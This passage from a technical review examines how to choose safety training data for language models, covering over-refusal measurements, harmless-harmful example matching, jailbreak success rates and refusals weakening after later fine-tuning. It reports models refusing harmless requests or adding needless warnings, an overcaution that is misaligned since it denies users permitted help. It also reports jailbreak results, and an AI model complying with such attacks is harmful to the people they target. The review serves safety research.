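Scoring a candidate requires only one pass through the model, without generating and judging an answer. The method was good at finding requests that some models refuse. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the original English pool and 61% of the selected requests, but for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

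As training data, the selected requests did little better than random ones from the same pool. Preference training on 2,400 selected requests reduced Llama 2's over-refusal on the hard part of OR-Bench from 76.5% to 73.8%, compared with 75.1% for random requests. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 52.3% to 49.5%, compared with 50.8%. The selected requests also gave slightly better results for both models on the researchers' own test. But since the random requests had almost no effect, the training may have been too weak to show how much selection can help. Pan and colleagues do not report an unsafe rate after this training, so its effect on safety is unknown.

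### Matching harmless examples to harmful ones

Many training mixtures balance the number of harmful and harmless prompts without checking which harmful prompts have a similar harmless one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), for example, uses equal numbers of each. Most of the harmless prompts are general instructions, and 10% come from OR-Bench.

A developer can check the match directly:

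1. Compute embeddings for the chosen harmful examples, the harmless examples that already have answers, and a pool of further harmless requests.
2. Set a distance within which two requests count as neighbours.
3. For each harmful example, find the nearest harmless ones and count how many with answers are within this distance.
4. Calculate the matched share, which is the share of harmful examples with at least one such neighbour.
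5. From the pool, add the harmless request that is a neighbour of the most unmatched harmful examples, and repeat.
6. Where the pool has no suitable request, write one by removing the harm from the harmful example.

Suppose the distance is 0.30 and the dataset has six harmful examples.

| Harmful example | Answered neighbours | Nearest request in the pool | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick a stranger's lock? | 0 | I'm locked out of my car. How do I get in? | 0.28 |
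| How do I break into a parked car? | 0 | I'm locked out of my car. How do I get in? | 0.21 |
| How do I forge an invoice? | 1 | (not needed) | |
| How do I poison a neighbour's dog? | 0 | Which plants are poisonous to dogs? | 0.24 |
| How do I secretly read my partner's messages? | 0 | How do I back up my messages? | 0.29 |
| Write a threat to my former boss | 0 | How do I ask my former boss for a reference? | 0.41 |

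The matched share starts at 1/6. The question about being locked out is a neighbour of two unmatched harmful examples, so adding it raises the share to 3/6. Adding the questions about plants and backups raises it to 5/6. The request for a reference is too far from the remaining harmful example to match it, so the developer writes a new one, such as a firm complaint to a former boss, and checks that its distance from that example is within 0.30. If it is, the four additions fill all five gaps.

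The procedure follows from the purity argument that errors occur where close neighbours need different responses. Suppose a user asks how to get into their own flat without a key. This request is at a distance of 0.20 from the lock-picking example and 0.16 from the newly added car example. Adding the car example therefore changes the nearest-neighbour rule's response from a refusal to an answer.

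Adding harmless examples can also make the rule less safe. A request about getting into someone else's car without a key might be 0.19 from the break-in example but only 0.10 from the question about being locked out. The rule refused this request before the locked-out question was added, and now answers it. The developer should run the check in the other direction too, and add a refusal wherever a new harmless example has no harmful neighbour close enough. *Safety for Whom?* does this by pairing each harmless request with a harmful paraphrase.

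No study has tested this matching procedure. The closest evidence comes from the trigger and pair experiments, in which a counterpart was written for each harmful example without counting neighbours first. Counting could reduce the number of examples needed, since some harmful requests already have a match and one harmless request can match several harmful ones. A fair test would compare the procedure with adding the same number of harmless examples drawn at random from the same pool. The result may also depend on the embedding. The Koala result is a reason to use the internal activations of the model being trained, since distance between activations helped predict which harmless questions were refused.

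### Harmful requests among the harmless ones

Mislabelling a harmful request as harmless trains the model to give it a helpful answer. For *EVOREFUSE*, three people reviewed the prompts in several over-refusal tests. They judged 97% of the prompts in XSTest safe. In OR-Bench, they judged 93% safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe, and in PHTest, 86% safe, 8% debatable and 6% unsafe.

If some requests in a supposedly harmless pool are actually harmful, selecting the ones that models refuse increases the harmful share. Suppose 2% of a pool of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. It refuses 180 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones, so 23% of the refused requests are harmful. Filters remove some of the harmful requests, but they are usually language models that make similar mistakes. People checked FalseReject's test set but not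 its training set.

Matching carries the same risk, because requests labelled harmless are most likely to be mislabelled when they closely resemble harmful ones. A person should therefore read the closest matches first. When a request is still ambiguous, a FalseReject-style answer helps only with the safe reading, so it does less harm than full compliance if the label is wrong.

### Stock refusals and stock warnings

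If every refusal in the data uses the same words, the refusals don't show which part of the request was the problem. The model may then begin its response to any similar-looking request with the same stock opening. Lu and colleagues analyse only the first token of the response because it largely determines whether a refusal follows.

*Safety for Whom?* gives some evidence that better harmless data can limit over-refusal. One version of its data reuses general refusals for the 20% of harmful prompts that had no accepted refusal of their own. When the harmless answers came from an outside dataset, this reuse raised over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 25.2%. The reuse also increased the number of refusals in the data, so their wording may not explain the rise. Whatever the cause, the rise disappeared when the harmless answers came from the model itself, with over-refusal at 4.4% with the reused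 refusals and 5.2% without them.

Answers to harmless prompts can also follow a template. All of FalseReject's answers acknowledge an unsafe reading of the prompt and end with advice to be careful. Its main measure counts a cautious partial answer as a success, so a model could score nearly 100% while adding a warning about violence to its instructions for killing a Python process. A developer who uses such data should count unnecessary warnings separately from refusals.

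### Gains that don't carry over to other tests

Lu and colleagues found that including answers to the XSTest questions in the fine-tuning data reduced Llama 3 8B's over-refusal on XSTest but not on OR-Bench. The smallest Qwen model refused slightly more on OR-Bench after this change. FalseReject had a milder form of the same problem, with almost no refusals left on its own test but many on OR-Bench.

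The harmless datasets in *Safety for Whom?* also reduced over-refusal on different kinds of requests. Training on the model's own answers to general requests mainly reduced it on XSTest, while training on the pairs mainly reduced it on held-out pairs. A set of 11,955 harmless requests with alarming wording mainly reduced it on other requests of that kind. These datasets differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which property mattered.

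A developer needs at least two over-refusal tests, including one from a source that supplied none of the harmless training examples. If over-refusal drops only on the test that shares a source with the training data, the new examples have probably filled a gap in phrasing without correcting the model's wider confusion between harmful and harmless requests.

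## Running the selection and counting the examples saved

How many examples a selection method saves depends on what the developer compares it with. The fairest comparison is with random examples from the same pool. In one large test, 10,000 chosen examples beat 30,000 random ones. Many other reports compare a small chosen set with a much larger dataset, which is weaker evidence. The savings are even harder to judge for reasoning models, because ten examples can be enough to make one refuse most harmful requests.

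### The loop in order

A full run has eight steps:

1. Choose tests of plain and disguised harmful requests, pseudo-harmful requests and general ability. Divide them into three parts: one for finding gaps, one for deciding when to stop, and one for the final result.
2. Train the model on random samples of several sizes from the pool, as a baseline.
3. Measure the gaps in the current data with embeddings, internal features or the model's failures on the first part of the tests.
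4. Choose a batch of harmful examples that fill the gaps and harmless ones that resemble them.
5. Obtain a response to each request and discard responses that fail a check.
6. Retrain the original model on everything chosen so far.
7. Measure safety and over-refusal together on the second part of the tests.
8. Go back to step 3, and stop when the results of step 7 no longer improve or the budget runs out. Then run the final tests once.

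The three parts of the tests should come from different sources, so that the second and third include harms and disguises missing from the first. Step 6 starts from the original model because continuing from the latest one would give the chosen examples more training than the random baseline received.

Suppose a developer starts with 200 random examples and adds batches of 200.

| Examples | Unsafe rate, gap-finding tests (%) | Unsafe rate, held-back tests (%) | Over-refusal, held-back tests (%) |
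|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 25 | 8 |
| 400 | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| 600 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| 800 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 15 |

The last batch still lowered the unsafe rate on the tests that guided the selection, but its only effect on the held-back tests was to increase over-refusal. The developer should therefore keep the model trained on 800 examples.

*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) applies a similar rule in every cycle. The model answers all the training prompts, a second model grades the answers, and two kinds of preference training use the grades to produce candidate models. The candidate that best balances safety and helpfulness goes on to the next cycle.

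The source of the responses in step 5 can greatly affect how well the model reasons after training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on 1,000 short refusals with fixed wording. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model was trained on refusals it had first rewritten in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, but the share of safe answers was 96.3% instead of 99.5%.

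### One-off selection and selection in rounds

Most studies of safety data, including those by Pham and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, choose all their examples at once. Active learning usually works in rounds, and each round uses what the model learned in the previous one.

Selecting examples in rounds makes no difference for some methods. If the pool and the distances between embeddings stay fixed, a greedy algorithm chooses the same 1,000 examples in five batches of 200 as in a single batch. Rounds can help only when the measure of a gap changes with the model, as when a developer looks for the model's current failures. They also take more compute, because retraining from the start on 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 examples means processing 3,000 examples instead of 1,000.

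Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, selected training data in rounds for small classifiers, not for a chat model. The classifiers sorted Reddit posts into self-harm, emergencies, three kinds of advice (medical, legal and financial) and harmless posts. The researchers started with 150 labelled posts and added 20 in each of five rounds from a pool of about 11,000. GPT-3.5 wrote five variations of each added post, which made 600 new examples per method, including the added posts themselves.

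The experiment compared four ways of choosing posts: random selection, the posts the current classifier was least certain about, a core-set, and the least certain posts within each cluster of embeddings. The F1 scores in the table are averages over five classifiers.

| Method | Emergency examples found | F1, posts only | F1, with variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| Least certain | 24 | 53.6 | 65.4 |
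| Core-set | 0 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Least certain in each cluster | 30 | 55.8 | 67.7 |

Selecting posts by both uncertainty and cluster gave the best average score, about four points above random selection. Writing variations of the selected posts helped much more, adding 12 points even when the posts were chosen at random.

The emergency counts are less informative than they look because they come from few posts. With five variations per post, 30 examples correspond to about five posts. Emergencies made up 3% of the test data, so 100 random posts would contain about three on average. They would contain none about 5% of the time and five or more about a fifth of the time. The core-set contained no emergencies, which suggests that core-set selection may miss rare harms, but this could be bad luck.

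The experiment also can't show how much selecting posts in rounds helped. Hassan and colleagues added posts in five rounds for every method and didn't test a version that chose all 100 posts with the first classifier. That comparison would separate the benefit of updating the classifier from the benefit of combining clusters with uncertainty.

Studies that train chat models in rounds have a similar limitation. *SURE* (2026) describes repeated cycles of building data, training on the safest of several responses, and checking the model on a separate test set. *STAR-S* (2026) trains a model on its own reasoning about safety rules for three rounds but reports its main results from the second-round model, possibly because the third round added little. Both methods improve the responses from round to round. To find out whether rounds also help in choosing requests, a researcher would have to compare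 selecting requests in rounds with selecting the same number all at once.

### Measuring sample efficiency

Sample efficiency can be expressed as a ratio:

sample efficiency = random examples needed / chosen examples needed

where both sets give the same result. A ratio of 1 means that choosing saved nothing. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, where choosing saved about 55 examples in 205, the ratio was about 1.4.

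The result has to include the over-refusal rate as well as the unsafe rate. In the invented example above, 800 chosen examples gave an unsafe rate of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 11%. If 1,200 random examples gave the same two rates, the ratio of random to chosen examples would be 1.5. If they gave the same unsafe rate but only 7% over-refusal, the random data would have produced a better model, and a ratio of 1.5 would be misleading.

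The chosen set and the random set should come from the same pool, with responses from the same source, and the developer should train on both with the same settings. The developer also needs random sets of several sizes, since a single one rarely matches the chosen set's result exactly.

Comparing a small chosen set only with a huge dataset doesn't show whether a small random set would have done just as well. For example, SafeChain, a safety dataset for reasoning models, contains 40,000 requests with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1 that a safety classifier had approved. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all of it and, separately, on a smaller set of 1,000 examples. The model complied with 79.4% of harmful requests before this training, 72.1% after training on the full dataset and 72.2% after training on the smaller set. A researcher who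 had used a selection method to choose those 1,000 examples could have claimed that they replaced a dataset 40 times as large, although nearly all of the 40,000 were unnecessary to begin with.

A large dataset may also have worse responses or a different mix of harmful and harmless requests. This concern applies to the comparisons for the 2,400-example set of Li and colleagues and the 8,000-example mixture in *Qwen-Scope*, both of which compared well with much larger amounts of WildJailbreak data. A comparison with random examples from the same pool avoids most of these problems.

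### Choosing preference pairs by direction

The largest equal-sized comparison uses preference data. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, pooled 259,000 pairs from five public safety datasets, with about half coming from CValues. Each pair has a preferred and a rejected response to the same request. The researchers chose 10,000 or 30,000 pairs before training.

The method represents each pair as a direction in the model's internal activity:

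z = h(preferred response) − h(rejected response)

Here h is the activity in the last layer, averaged over the response. For a question about selling drugs, z might point from sales advice towards a refusal. If z points in nearly the same direction for two pairs, the second pair probably adds little, even if their topics differ.

To compare the pairs, the method finds the 50 main directions in the largest dataset and adds directions that appear only in the others. It measures how far each z extends along every direction and squares the results, while giving less weight to unusual values in the added directions. The squares form a feature vector φ, whose length q is the pair's strength.

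Squaring discards the sign, so two pairs that push the model in opposite ways along the 50 shared directions look identical. This could cause problems if the datasets disagreed about which kind of response to prefer.

The selection tries to maximise

log det(L + εI), where Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ × qⱼ × exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The exponential is the similarity of pairs i and j, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. For two pairs with similarity s, the determinant is almost exactly

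q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Suppose the method has already chosen a pair of strength 1. Adding a candidate with strength 1.2 and similarity 0.95 to that pair gives a determinant of 0.14, while adding one with strength 1 and similarity 0.2 gives 0.96. The method prefers the second candidate, although it is weaker, because it adds a new direction. In practice, a greedy algorithm adds one pair at a time, weighting the gain in the log-determinant by 0.9 and strength by 0.1.

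The table gives the average attack success rate (%) over four tests. The first and last rows don't depend on the budget.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 | Llama 3.2 3B, 30,000 | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 | Gemma 3 1B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 25.4 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Random | 19.1 | 18.9 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| K-means | 9.3 | 10.2 | 28.7 | 25.2 |
| Strength without the log-determinant | 9.2 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 23.1 |
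| Full method | 4.4 | 3.4 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| All 259,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

On both models, 10,000 chosen pairs did better than 30,000 random ones, so the sample efficiency was above 3. On Llama it was probably below 26, because all 259,000 pairs did better than the chosen 10,000. Narrowing this range would require training on random sets of intermediate sizes. On Gemma, the chosen pairs did better than the whole pool.

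Over-refusal doesn't explain the advantage of chosen pairs. After training on 30,000 chosen pairs, the Llama model refused 15.7% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 16.0% after training on the same number of random pairs. For Gemma, the rates were 22.3% and 24.4%. These rates make the result more convincing than most comparisons that report results only for harmful requests.

With 30,000 pairs, k-means accounted for more than half of the improvement over random selection. Random selection had been hard to beat on general instructions but did poorly here, perhaps because the five datasets contain so much repetition.

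The log-determinant mattered mainly with the smaller budget. With 30,000 Llama pairs, a simpler version that ranked pairs by strength did almost as well as the full method. A pair's strength is high when its preferred and rejected responses differ greatly, for example when one refuses and the other gives detailed instructions. Part of the gain may come from choosing pairs with a clear contrast, regardless of which harms they cover.

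On a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 random pairs already cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 81.7% to 6.5%, and the chosen pairs cut it to 0.2%. On WildJailbreak, the rate was 7.0% with random pairs and 3.5% with chosen pairs, a difference of only seven answers out of 200.

### Small sets for reasoning models

Several datasets for reasoning models have about 1,000 examples. One of them, *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), started with 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, and removing near-duplicates left 41,000. Given a safety policy in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and an answer for each request. GPT-4o then scored the results from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the right policy, and sound reasoning.

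Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three. To reduce these to 1,000, the researchers repeatedly removed an example whose source and harm category were both over-represented. This simple form of coverage keeps large categories from crowding out small ones.

The researchers compared STAR-1 with SafeChain on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average unsafe rate over four tests.

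| Training data | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.6 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 33.9 | 32.9 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with medium scores | 24.0 | 16.1 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 9.7 | 6.7 |

STAR-1 was far better than either SafeChain set, but it differs from them in its requests, reasoning and filtering. The comparison between medium-scoring and top-scoring examples is more direct, and suggests that response quality matters. The table doesn't include a set of 1,000 random examples from the 41,000, which would show how much the whole selection contributed.

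R1-ACT gives stronger evidence that responses explain much of the gain. For R1-ACT, In and colleagues drew 900 harmful requests at random from SafeChain and added 100 harmless ones. They kept the first sentence of the original reasoning, inserted a judgement beginning "I think this instruction is", and ended the harmful examples with a fixed sentence that stopped the reasoning. The 8B model complied with 9.8% of harmful requests after training on these examples, compared with 72.2% after training on 1,000 ordinary SafeChain examples. Better coverage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the harmful requests were a random sample from the same dataset. The mix of harmful and harmless requests may account for some of it.

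Adding the 100 harmless examples cut the 8B model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions from 75% to 12%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose only from 7.8% to 9.8%. The 7B model's over-refusal fell from 78% to 30%, but its compliance with harmful requests rose more, from 4% to 17%.

STAR-1 had the same problem because its 1,000 requests were all harmful. Wang and colleagues turned them into similar but harmless requests and kept 915 after checking. Adding these reduced over-refusal from 31.1% to 21.9%, averaged over two models, but raised the unsafe rate from 6.0% to 9.7%.

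### Refusal after ten examples

Xie and colleagues reduced the number of examples even further, training s1.1-7B on ten from each of three datasets. DirectRefusal is the set of short fixed refusals from their earlier experiment. The unsafe rate in the table is an average over JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe rate (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
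|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 0.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 10.7 | 48.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 50.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 1.8 | 69.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 1.6 | 18.8 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 11.6 | 56.2 |

Training on ten examples removed most of the unsafe answers, but the model then refused about half or more of XSTest's harmless questions. The R1-ACT examples in this experiment were all harmful requests, which probably explains why over-refusal was so much higher than with the full set. Xie and colleagues also found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 often repeated stock phrases from their training data when they refused.

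Ten requests can't cover the many kinds of harm and disguise in these tests. More plausibly, the model could already recognise harm and the training made it act on that ability. Experiments by In and colleagues directly support this. Reasoning models could distinguish harmful from harmless requests about as well as ordinary chat models, but often answered the harmful ones anyway. Telling the 8B model to judge each request before responding reduced its compliance from 82.7% to 51.0% without any training.

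A low unsafe rate after training on a small set is therefore poor evidence of good coverage. The developer should also train a baseline on 10 or 50 random examples. If the baseline has nearly the same unsafe rate, the selected examples have mostly triggered a general tendency to refuse.

Coverage can still matter for requests that this habit misses, such as the unfamiliar disguises in the TRIDENT experiments. It may matter even more for teaching a model when not to refuse. The other 949 examples in R1-ACT lowered the unsafe rate by 10 points and the over-refusal rate by 37. A fair test of coverage would compare chosen and random sets that produce the same over-refusal rate, and test them on harms and disguises absent from both sets.

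### Durability under later fine-tuning

Companies often train a safe model further for a particular task, which can weaken its refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang et al., ACL 2026) tested whether the choice of safety data affects how long those refusals last.

Researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 52,000 everyday conversations and some or all of 7,774 safety examples. To choose a subset, they used a model's internal activity to measure how similar each safety example was to the data for a later task. They kept the most similar examples, the least similar, or a random sample. Then they trained the model on the later task and measured how often its responses were unsafe.

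| Later training | 1,000 random (%) | 5,000 most similar (%) | 5,000 random (%) | 5,000 least similar (%) | All 7,774 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Alpaca instructions | 56.3 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 48.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 100 requests for lists | 77.0 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 76.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 64.0 |

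The effect of safety data usually wore off sooner when that data resembled the later training data. The suggested reason is that both datasets rely on the same parts of the model, so learning the new task overwrites the refusals. With 5,000 examples, the most and least similar sets differed by three to five points on three of the tasks. The difference was reversed for the 100 harmful answers.

The largest difference that Hsiung and colleagues emphasise, 10.3 points, includes a comparison on Llama 2 13B after training on dialogue summaries. On that model, the most similar sets already had a higher average unsafe rate before the later training, 16.7% compared with 10.3%. Some of the apparent difference in durability may therefore have existed before that training.

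The amount of safety data had a larger effect than its similarity. Using all the examples instead of 5,000 random ones made a difference of 3.3 points before training on Alpaca and 9.0 points after. A small set that looks sufficient after safety training may prove too small after further fine-tuning. A developer who expects to fine-tune further should repeat the comparison between chosen and random examples afterwards.

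These results could conflict with the advice to match safety data to users' requests. If a hospital plans to fine-tune a model on medical conversations, the effect of medical safety examples may fade sooner, but leaving them out would create a gap where the hospital most needs protection. Adding safety examples during the later training seems better. When safety examples made up 3% of the dialogue data, the unsafe rate for the 5,000 random examples was 3.3% instead of 36.7%.

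### The cost of choosing

Selecting by direction required one pass through all 259,000 pairs. On four A800 GPUs, this pass took 24 minutes for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and the remaining selection steps took 15 seconds. Training on the chosen 30,000 pairs took another 90 minutes, for a total of 114 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for training on the entire pool.

Random selection would have needed only the 90 minutes of training. In the time the selection took, the developer could have trained on about 8,000 more random pairs. This probably wouldn't have helped much, since the attack success rate hardly changed between 10,000 and 30,000 random pairs. Where random data still brings steady gains, training on the extra pairs might be a better use of the time.

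Selecting a very small training set can easily take more work than training on it. Training an 8B model on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight A5000 GPUs, but building the dataset required reasoning and scores for about 41 requests for every one kept. The small set shortened training and limited the loss of reasoning ability. DeepSeek-R1 still had to write all 41,000 responses, so a developer with a budget for writing or labelling should count all of them.

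An earlier method, *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trains a selector to remove examples that make a model less safe during ordinary fine-tuning. It gives every example a weight and trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted data and one on the same data plus trusted safe examples. If the second copy fits an example worse than the first, that example probably conflicts with safety, so its weight falls. Training then uses only the highest-ranked examples.

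Shen and colleagues report a win rate 8.5% higher than with random selection on Llama 3 8B and 9.7% higher on another model. Training the selector takes substantial extra compute, but is needed only once per dataset. They also found that a selector trained with one model could choose data for another, so training it with a small model can reduce the compute needed. Another version uses less compute by omitting the copy trained on the weighted data alone.

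By contrast, a ranking based on a model's own failures, like that of Gupta and colleagues, needs new answers whenever the model changes. Generating them in every round would be worthwhile only if the updated ranking saved more work than it took to generate the answers.

### Repeated runs

Training the same model twice on the same data can give different results because of random choices during training. Suppose the unsafe rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points across runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gain of three points could easily be chance. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.3 points.

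The random baseline needs several draws as well as several training runs, because a single sample may be unusually good or bad. Repeated draws are especially important in the ten-example experiment, where replacing one request changes a tenth of the data. For DOG-DPO, Zhang and colleagues list a single random seed for training. Their large gains over random selection are unlikely to be an accident of that seed, but the difference between 3.9% and 3.4% on Llama could well be.

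The uncertainty carries over to the number of examples saved. When the unsafe rate falls slowly as random data increases, a small error in the rate causes a large error in the sample efficiency. If 1,000 extra random examples reduce the rate by one percentage point, a two-point error changes the estimated number saved by 2,000. A range is therefore better than a single ratio.

### Judge error

Automated judges add another source of error. If a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, then

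measured unsafe rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

A model with a true unsafe rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.7%, and one with a true rate of 6% would have a measured rate of 10.1%. The second model gives three times as many unsafe answers, but its measured rate is only 1.5 times as high.

This kind of error needn't distort the sample efficiency, because if the judge has the same error rates on both models, equal measured rates still mean equal true rates. Distortion is more likely when the two datasets teach different styles of response, since the judge may detect a short stock refusal more reliably than a long answer that declines only part of a request.

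Two evaluations of STAR-1 show how much the choice of measure can matter. Both teams trained a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the dataset and tested it on 250 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard to detect unsafe answers and found a rate of 12.4%. In and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to detect compliance and found a rate of 51.2%. The training settings differed, and a model can comply with a disguised request, such as one for a crime story, without writing anything dangerous. Researchers therefore can't combine these rates to calculate how many examples a method saved.

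The judge that helps choose the data should not be the only one that tests the result. If it misses some kind of harmful answer, the selection will never treat that failure as a gap, and the final test will miss it too. A second judge and a sample of answers read by people can reveal these failures. The sample should include answers the judges disagree on and some that both rate as safe.
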